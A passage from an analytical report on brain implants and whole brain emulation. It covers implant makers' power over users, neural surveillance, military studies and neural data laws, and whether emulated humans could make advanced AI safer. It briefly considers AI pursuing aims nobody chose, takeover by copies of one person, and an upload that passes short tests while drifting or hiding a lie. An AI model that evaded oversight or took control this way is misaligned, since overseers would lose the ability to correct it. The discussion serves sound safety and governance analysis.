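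Shulman notes that such a force could defend a liberal democratic constitution as well as a totalitarian one. The copies would be loyal to whatever values the saved file contained, so the people who chose and tested the file would hold the real power. Their mistakes would also last, because officers restored from the same file would go on enforcing a law after everyone else wanted to change it. Shulman advises selecting, testing and bringing up the first emulations with great care, since later superorganisms may descend from them. A singleton formed by treaty would have several lineages watching one another, but they could agree to rule everyone else together.

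## How augmented people, and those who control implants, could gain power

Brain implants could give their users an advantage over everyone else, or give the companies and states that control the devices power over the users. Today's implants offer healthy people almost no advantage, but their makers already have some control over the patients who depend on them. A government could not staff its police with copies of an implant user, as it might with emulations, because nobody can copy a living brain.

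### How long an early lead would last

The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, warns that access to brain-computer interfaces may be unequal. How much this matters depends on how much enhancement helps and how quickly it gets cheaper.

Suppose two consultants each earn $100,000 a year, and their pay rises with their output. An implant would make either of them 16% more productive, the gain calculated earlier for a healthy typist with a perfect link. It costs $60,000 and lasts ten years. One consultant buys it immediately and earns an extra $16,000 a year. The other can spend only $15,000, and no bank will lend him the rest. If the price halves every three years, he can buy an implant after six years, when it costs

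$60,000 × 2^(−6/3) = $15,000.

By then his colleague has earned an extra $96,000, which leaves her $36,000 ahead after paying for her implant. From that point they are equally productive. If the price never fell, he would never catch up, and she would gain $300,000 over 30 years after paying for three implants. If she earned a 5% return on the extra money, she would gain about $550,000.

The implant may not last ten years. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), an assessment of military uses by the research organisation RAND, estimates that most implanted sensors last two to five years. If the consultant had to buy a new implant at full price every five years, her 30-year gain would fall from $300,000 to $120,000. Electronics usually get cheaper quickly, but brain surgery might not, and a maker without competitors has little reason to cut its prices.

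In finance, an implant would be worth most to people who are already rich. If it raised investment returns by one percentage point, someone with $100,000 would gain $1,000 in the first year, and someone with $1 billion would gain $10 million. An investor who earned 6% a year instead of 5% would have a third more money after 30 years. But other investors would buy the same implant once it proved profitable, and competition between them would shrink the extra return.

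A lead in research could feed on itself if enhanced scientists designed better implants. Suppose each new generation takes two years to design and three years to test in patients. Designers who were 16% more productive would finish the next one in

3 + 2/1.16 ≈ 4.7 years

instead of five. Clinical trials would take as long as before, so the lead would grow slowly.

### Why hybrids do not multiply

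An employer can make a thousand copies of one excellent emulated lawyer, but to get a thousand hybrid lawyers they have to recruit a thousand people, each of whom needs an operation and time to learn to use the device. If the implants made them 16% more productive, they would do the work of 1,160 ordinary lawyers. Even an implant that made its user ten times as productive would give her only the output of ten people. That could make her very rich or win her a close election, but she would still need other people to carry out most of what she wanted.

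The maker of an implant can copy its software, though, and profit from every user at once. If a million users each gained $16,000 a year and the maker charged them half, it would collect $8 billion a year, about as much as the owner of the million copied workers earns in the earlier example. The largest fortunes from hybrids would therefore probably go to the companies that make the implants.

### Depending on the maker

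Switching to a rival's implant means more brain surgery, so a user can't easily leave a maker that raises its fees or removes a feature. Users can also lose support because a company fails. Second Sight, the American maker of the Argus II retinal implant, stopped supporting it after running short of money, and some users' implants later broke and nobody would repair them. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that losing the ability to control machines by thought might cause psychological harm to someone who had become used to it.

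The maker of a speech implant has more direct power, because its software determines the user's words. The GAO notes that an inaccurate translation might indicate legal or medical consent that the user did not intend to give. A dishonest operator could fake such consent, and a user with no other way to communicate would struggle to object.

### Reading brains and breaking into devices

Employers can collect neural data without implants. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes SmartCap headbands, which monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. It also describes a Chinese electric power company that has reportedly sent workers home, or removed them from critical posts, after sensors in their hats gave warnings. Binnendijk and colleagues reported in 2020 that Chinese factories, public transport, state-owned companies and the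 military increasingly used such devices, in some cases to detect signs of depression, anxiety or rage.

Better decoding would make neural data more valuable. Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025) lists health, emotions, personality and willingness to take risks among what such data could reveal. A manager might use it to learn how little pay a job applicant would accept, or which workers were thinking of forming a union. Old recordings could also become more revealing. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked in The Colorado Sun (2025) what a company might be able to read in five years from data it collects today.

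Outsiders could also hack implants. The GAO warns that cyberattacks might expose brain data or interfere with how a device works. An attacker who took over a movement implant could steal recordings or send the cursor to the wrong place. An implant that stimulates the brain is more dangerous, because an attacker could change the stimulation. Binnendijk and colleagues think it conceivable that someone could eventually send commands or even thoughts to a brain this way, but they put this far in the future, and even implant makers cannot do it yet.

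| Form of control | What present devices permit |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing repairs or updates | Makers can do this now |
| Altering a speech implant's output | Whoever controls the software could do this |
| Monitoring tiredness and attention | Sensors in headwear can do this roughly |
| Reading intended words | Implants can do this in users who are trying to speak |
| Stealing data or disrupting a device | Possible if security is weak |
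| Reading political opinions | No reliable method |
| Inserting chosen thoughts | No known method |

### Could a regime detect dissent?

Binnendijk and colleagues quote ethicists who warned two decades earlier that brain-computer interfaces might make "totalitarian control" possible. The argument is that a dictatorship can normally see only what people say and do, so people who hate the regime can hide it until they find enough allies to act. A device that revealed their hostility could let the police arrest them before they organised, and one that could also change moods might make the arrests unnecessary.

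No present device comes close to this. Stanford University's review calls headlines about mind-reading implants exaggerated, since scientists understand the circuits in only a few areas of the brain. Speech decoders rely on willing users who help to train them, and a prisoner could refuse. This protection may weaken if makers can train decoders on other people's recordings, as Neuralink has begun to do.

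Even a fairly accurate detector would accuse far more innocent people than dissidents. Suppose a regime tests 10 million workers, of whom 1% are dissidents, with a device that flags 90% of dissidents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The results would be

dissidents flagged: 100,000 × 0.9 = 90,000

others flagged: 9,900,000 × 0.05 = 495,000.

More than five out of six people flagged would be innocent. A regime that cared about accuracy would learn more from phones and informants, which it already has. A crueller regime might accept the false accusations, because workers who believed the device could read their minds would be afraid to talk to each other even if it could not. The regime would still need police to act on the results, unless copied officials had replaced the police.

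The regime would also have to get devices onto people's heads. Forcing a whole population to have surgery would be slow and hard to hide, so workplace safety headbands are a more plausible start. A company could introduce them to prevent accidents, and the state could later demand the data or install new software.

### What military studies expect

Armed forces can order people to wear equipment and have strong reasons to want an advantage over rivals. Binnendijk and colleagues ran a one-day game in July 2018 to find out which interfaces soldiers might use. Military and technical experts planned two urban missions, clearing a building and responding to an ambush, using a set of imagined future devices.

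The players found the most uses for devices that would help them combine information and make decisions, control drones and robots by thought, or improve their physical performance. They rarely chose cognitive enhancement or training, perhaps because the missions were short. They thought direct brain-to-brain communication could transform how a team clears a building, but might not be ready by 2040. The organisers told the players what each device could do, so the game is evidence of which devices soldiers would want, but not of whether engineers can build them.

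Another team, looking for weaknesses, suggested that an enemy could jam the brain's faint electrical signals or intercept data on soldiers' mental states. A shielded helmet might prevent jamming but would be heavy and restrict the soldier's view. Soldiers who relied on the interface might also forget how to fight without it. Officers at headquarters who could monitor every soldier's brain might start to overrule squad leaders, who know their soldiers from months of training together.

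Binnendijk and colleagues also consider the argument that AI could make battles too fast for human decisions, and that people might then be able to keep up only by using an interface. The earlier objection to Musk's case for merging applies here too, though a faster link might help someone steering a drone more than an officer judging a target.

British and German defence planners were more enthusiastic in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), which is not official policy in either country. They called humans the "weakest link" in modern warfare, according to *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), a critical summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. UK Strategic Command (2021) argued that those who could use the technology would have an advantage over those who could not or would not. Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation*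 (2025) judged that laboratory gains from exoskeletons, such as less muscle effort, had not yet translated convincingly into military usefulness.

The US military research agency DARPA has funded brain interfaces far more ambitious than Neuralink's. One programme aimed to read from a million neurons and write to 100,000. Another is trying to read from and write to several points in the brain without surgery. But *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025) finds that no central body coordinates American work on augmentation, and that biotechnology received less than 4% of DARPA's budget in 2024. According to the paper, China moves civilian discoveries into military use much faster, and its military institutes are reportedly pursuing gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and brain monitoring for soldiers.

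Davis and colleagues want the United States to spend more, and they base much of their case on such reports of China's intentions. They do not show that either country has soldiers whose implants make them fight better. They also warn of a security dilemma, in which each country enhances its soldiers because it fears the other will. An agreement to stop would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't easily see what a state does to its soldiers in laboratories.

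Wounded soldiers may be the first to use military implants. *Wounds and Vulnerabilities* discusses research that would enrol injured members of special operations forces, and argues that scientists who work with the military on treatments could help shape later uses in combat. In either case, consent is a problem because a soldier may find it hard to refuse a commanding officer. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest giving soldiers a way to object outside the chain of command.

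### What the law requires in late 2026

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-sensing headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had backed the amendment.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on neural data. According to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the federal health privacy law covers data collected in medical settings but not most data from consumer devices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include some misuse of neural data.

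Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) reports that five states have passed their own neural data laws since 2024: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. In Connecticut, a business generally may process neural data only if this is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents, and it needs consent to sell the data or use it for targeted advertising. Montana requires express consent for collection, marketing and research, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

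The definitions leave gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* points out that Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system. The law may therefore not cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. Montana's law covers those nerves but excludes information inferred from physical signs of neural activity. People may also have to rely on state officials to enforce their rights, although Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that bills in Illinois and Vermont would let them sue.

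California has gone further on workplaces. From January 2027, a law signed on 30 September 2026 will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotions. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) describes exceptions for safety and for some work that federal rules or contracts require, including defence work. The safety exception probably allows headbands that detect tiredness, one of the main workplace uses of neural data today. Penalties are at most $500 per violation. If a court counted each worker as one violation, an employer that illegally monitored 1,000 people would owe up to $500,000, which a large company could easily afford.

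UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to make workplace use strictly voluntary, to stop employers from sharing a worker's neural data without that worker's approval, and to ensure that rules on enhancement don't worsen inequality. It also asks them to prohibit pressuring anyone to use enhancement, and to prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or to enforce political conformity.

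None of this is legally binding. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the European Union's AI Act drew partly on UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI, so the neurotechnology recommendation might also lead to binding laws. A government that wanted to search its citizens' brains for dissent would have little reason to pass such laws.

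## Whether emulations would change who controls advanced AI

The owners of implants and emulations could lose their power too if advanced AI pursued aims that nobody had chosen. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that emulated humans could prevent this. They have proposed running fast copies of trusted people to do safety research, gradually raising an emulation to superhuman ability, or studying one as a working example of human values. All three plans look less promising because AGI is expected to arrive before emulation. They look much stronger if governments halt AI development long enough for emulation to come first.

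### Trusted copies as safety researchers

Salamon presented joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She thinks the present situation can't last and will end in human extinction, totalitarian rule, or an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) that people may or may not control. A period of emulation would not last either, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones. But she thinks it would probably improve the chances of a good outcome.

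Much of her case is that faster emulations would have more time to work on safety. If their country had a four-year lead, as the United States did in the nuclear race, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years for this work, compared with 20 at five times human speed.

Emulations would also think faster whenever computers got faster. Faster chips normally make dangerous AI easier to build each year without giving people more time to think about it. But if an experiment needs as much computing as an hour of an emulation's thought, it will always feel like an hour to the emulation, however fast the chips become.

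Salamon also expects copies to be more predictable than other people, because testers could restart them repeatedly and confine them to carefully defined roles. She compares this to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might rule it out.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that society could choose unusually intelligent and ethical people to upload, and that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in humans. He thinks society could survive a bad choice, because none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world and the brain's messy design would slow an emulation's attempts to improve itself. His comparison with living people leaves out that emulations could be copied, and Salamon lists a takeover by copies of one person among the dangers. Eth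 also concedes that in Hanson's competitive economy, employers would select emulations for profit rather than ethics, and firms might neglect safety to keep up.

Bostrom's objection, as Eth summarises it, is that humanity would have to survive two dangerous changes, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of a more powerful AI. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to AI, r_E the risk from emulation, and r_A the risk from AI that emulations have helped to build. Emulation first is safer only if

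1 − (1 − r_E)(1 − r_A) < r₀.

Nobody knows the real values, but if r₀ were 20% and r_E were 5%, emulations would have to bring the risk from AI below about 16%. Eth expects emulations to manage the second change much better than biological humans would, because they would think faster and probably make fewer mistakes.

### An emulation as a superintelligence, or as a guide to human values

Another plan is to turn an emulation into the superintelligence, starting with someone who has human values and enhancing that person in stages. Eth thinks emulations would try to avoid changes that made them into people they didn't want to be. He suggests that a well-coordinated group of emulations from diverse cultures might come to want roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

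Salamon is more cautious, warning that once anyone starts editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". Others had similar doubts at a workshop organised by the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on emulation, and summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, wondered whether an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. He also doubted that emulation could keep people competitive with AI, noting that not much could have kept horses competitive with cars. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought engineered AI would be a better starting point for a system that improves itself.

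*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* agrees with Goertzel. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret in a brain than in a system whose design is controlled by engineers. Everyone would also have to stop improving ordinary AI during the enhancement, which the memo considers unlikely without a global moratorium.

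Using an emulation as a reference for human values would take fewer copies. Researchers could study how it makes moral judgements and use the results to train AI. Eth suggests that fast emulations could also give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour than living people could. But an emulation running at five times human speed, at an estimated $40,000 an hour, would provide five hours of feedback for the price of 200 hours from an expert who charges $200 an hour.

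The memo's author doubts that an emulation is needed as a reference for human values. Language models have already learned a lot about those values from human writing, and researchers can interview people. Emulation would require a scan that kills the person, and if values vary a lot, one emulation would be unrepresentative, so more people would have to be scanned. Neuroscientists might also learn how the brain forms values long before they could emulate a whole one.

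An emulation could add most by showing what someone would conclude after decades of further thought, which an interview can't reveal. This is also the hardest case, because the emulation would have to stay faithful to the person for decades and nobody could check its conclusions against the original's.

### Which objections a halt would remove

The memo objects that trusted copies would arrive after AGI, cost far more than either people or AI, and run only a few times faster than a person. It also questions whether an upload would keep the character that made the original trustworthy, since someone might agree to a fatal scan and wake up "effectively drunk or insane".

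Eth is less worried about imperfect uploads because the brain tolerates small disturbances. Both views could be partly right. The memo notes that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But an upload with slightly wrong learning rules could pass a short test and still change over time, which matters most for a copy meant to spend years on safety research.

Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The memo argues that developers can see far more of what happens inside language models than inside emulations, and will have put more work into testing them. *Whole brain emulation* (Hilton, 2022), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that emulations might instead be easier to understand, because people have so much experience of human minds. An engineer could record every variable in either system, but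 it would be hard to know which ones reveal a lie. Experience of human behaviour helps with that only if the emulation still behaves like a human.

A long halt in AI development would remove some of these objections and leave others:

| Objection | Effect of a long halt |
|---|---|
| Emulations arrive too late | Fails if the halt lasts until they have done their work |
| AI is cheaper | Weakens, but existing AI may still be cheaper |
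| Living researchers are cheaper | Fails only if chips become far cheaper during the halt |
| Emulations are only slightly faster | Remains, but matters less without a race |
| An upload may lose its character | Remains, but engineers have longer to test for it |
| Enhancement may change its values | Remains |
| Language models and interviews already reveal human values | Remains |

The main expected benefit of emulations was more time for research, but a halt long enough to make them useful would also give living researchers more time. The case for emulation during a halt is therefore strongest if safety research needs centuries of thought, or if the halt will probably end before living researchers finish.

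If AGI arrives before emulation, its owners will also have a large say in who gets uploaded. They will control many of the chips and much of the research that emulation needs, and they are unlikely to build copies that would take control of AI from them. Wiley reports that Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, raised the danger of a single malicious person becoming an all-powerful upload. Goertzel preferred broad democratic control of AI to rule by a small elite, while Wiley feared that majorities would mistreat minorities. Copying trusted people doesn't settle their disagreement, because somebody still has to decide whom to trust.

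### What the moratorium calculation shows

The memo's author sees almost no role for emulations if AI development continues freely. The estimate of their value therefore assumes that AGI exists, a moratorium has stopped further AI development, and researchers use the pause to build emulations.

Let h be the chance per month that the moratorium collapses, which the calculation treats as constant. Emulations take T months to build, and spending money before AGI makes them arrive Δ months sooner. The money helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months. The chance of that is about

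h × Δ × e^(−hT),

where e^(−hT) is the chance that the moratorium lasts T months. The result is largest when h = 1/T, which means the moratorium lasts T months on average. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it is

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.0092,

or about 0.9 percentage points. The same formula gives smaller gains for shorter and longer moratoriums:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from arriving 0.3 months sooner |
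|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 percentage points |

The extra money probably won't affect whether emulations are ready before a moratorium ends, because a fragile moratorium will probably collapse too soon even with the money, and a stable one will probably last long enough without it.

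The memo's author uses 0.3 percentage points as a more typical gain, then multiplies it by a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that a moratorium is politically possible in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in existential risk if emulations arrive in time:

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Spending $100 million would therefore reduce existential risk by about three in a million.

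Nearly every input is a guess. The 0.3-month figure combines guesses about how much time the whole field's work before AGI would save and what share of that saving one funder could claim. If AGI is five years away, for example, the assumption is that the field saves one month and a $100 million donor gets credit for 30% of it. The 12-month build time is also a guess, and the memo elsewhere forecasts that emulation will take several years after AGI. Raising both of the 10% probabilities to 30% would make the investment nine times as valuable.

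The formula also counts emulations as a success as soon as they arrive. If they then needed two more years to do useful safety research, the moratorium would have to last 36 months, and the largest possible gain would fall to 0.3 percentage points.

If a moratorium were imposed before AGI, emulation might take decades, but early spending could save years instead of days. The largest possible gain depends only on the fraction of the build time saved, so cutting two years from a 22-year project would add at most 3.3 percentage points. The memo's result is a reasonable argument against large donations if AGI is close, but it has little bearing on a world that stops short of AGI.

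### Could brain research speed up AI first?

Funding emulation might also bring dangerous AI sooner. Salamon points out that emulation depends on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in any of them helps neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's principles without copying a particular brain. Developers of neuromorphic AI can stop as soon as they have a working system. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* predicts that emulation efforts would probably advance neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude, distorted human mind.

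According to Eth, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that comes with copying a whole human brain. Partial success at emulation could therefore be worse than failure.

An emulation project might produce such a system accidentally. If its researchers couldn't work out how neurons learn over hours and days, they could train an artificial network to handle that learning. The result might behave like a person for half a minute, then less like one as the artificial learning rules changed it. AI companies could use the same method to make partial brain models more capable, and they would have no reason to make them more human.

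Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads project, a proposal to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, use machine learning to infer an artificial network, and compare that network with the living mouse and a scan of its brain's wiring. The project would cost about $10 million, and the group hoped it would succeed without a full understanding of neuroscience.

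At the Carboncopies workshop, Koene and Sandberg replied that emulation research won't necessarily reveal much that AI developers can use. Wiley explains that researchers might copy what neurons do without learning the brain's algorithms, which is close to Hanson's comparison with porting software. This argument is stronger for scanning than for modelling, because the plan in the 2025 review depends on finding general rules that connect the brain's structure with its activity, and an AI company might well learn something from them.

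Foresight Institute records "no consensus" on whether the neuroscience would speed up AI without making it safer, and doesn't rebut this spillover argument. It also lists possible benefits, including better human oversight of AI. One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, stressed the need to keep technical insights confidential.

The only numerical reply is the memo's estimate, mentioned earlier, of about a day for $100 million. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying them gives

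0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 of a year, or about 0.8 days.

The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The 3% figure is a judgement based partly on a list of past advances in deep learning, few of which drew much on brain research. That record is weak evidence about a project close to success.

The memo's author also considers a sudden breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings AGI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10% of AI progress, and a 7% share of one year's gain is about 2.6 days. This average includes a small chance that AGI arrives five years sooner, which is what critics of emulation research fear. On the central estimates, the same $100 million would shorten the later wait for emulation by about nine days.

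### Fund it, restrain it, or study its governance first

Salamon concluded only that speeding up emulation was "at least worth investigating". Foresight Institute says the strategy makes sense only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could bring emulation forward significantly, and the effort would not create other serious risks. Its workshop gave grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to projects that participants voted for, including a survey of scanning methods. Grants this small could help researchers plan, but they won't bring emulation forward much.

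Eth would fund only work that helps emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He recommends nanoscale probes that could study a living brain in fine detail, because he thinks emulation needs more detail while neuromorphic AI needs more understanding. But he expects the probes to be very useful to neuroscience in general, which would help neuromorphic AI. The more recent plan to scan dead tissue and learn the rules from small animals may not need the probes.

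The memo's author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, because early money does more per dollar, but considers $1 billion a poor investment. This assessment covers only the use of emulations to make AI safer, and someone who wants to treat brain diseases or live longer would count other benefits.

Anyone convinced by the spillover argument would want to restrict the research, especially work on how the brain learns. Exempting work that maps the brain's wiring would not make the plan for trusted copies workable, because that work alone could produce at best an emulation with no lasting memory.

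In 2022, Hilton was reasonably confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall. He thought work on emulation could be extremely valuable for people pessimistic about other kinds of AI, if it made emulation substantially more likely to come first. Current forecasts suggest that extra funding would not do that unless AI development halted.

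Governance research is useful whether emulation or AGI comes first, and it doesn't require discovering how the brain learns. Lawyers and policy researchers could work out now who may authorise a scan, who may run the copies, and whether an AI moratorium should allow emulation research to continue. If AGI comes first, governments may have only a few years to settle these questions before the AGI's owners can build an emulation.
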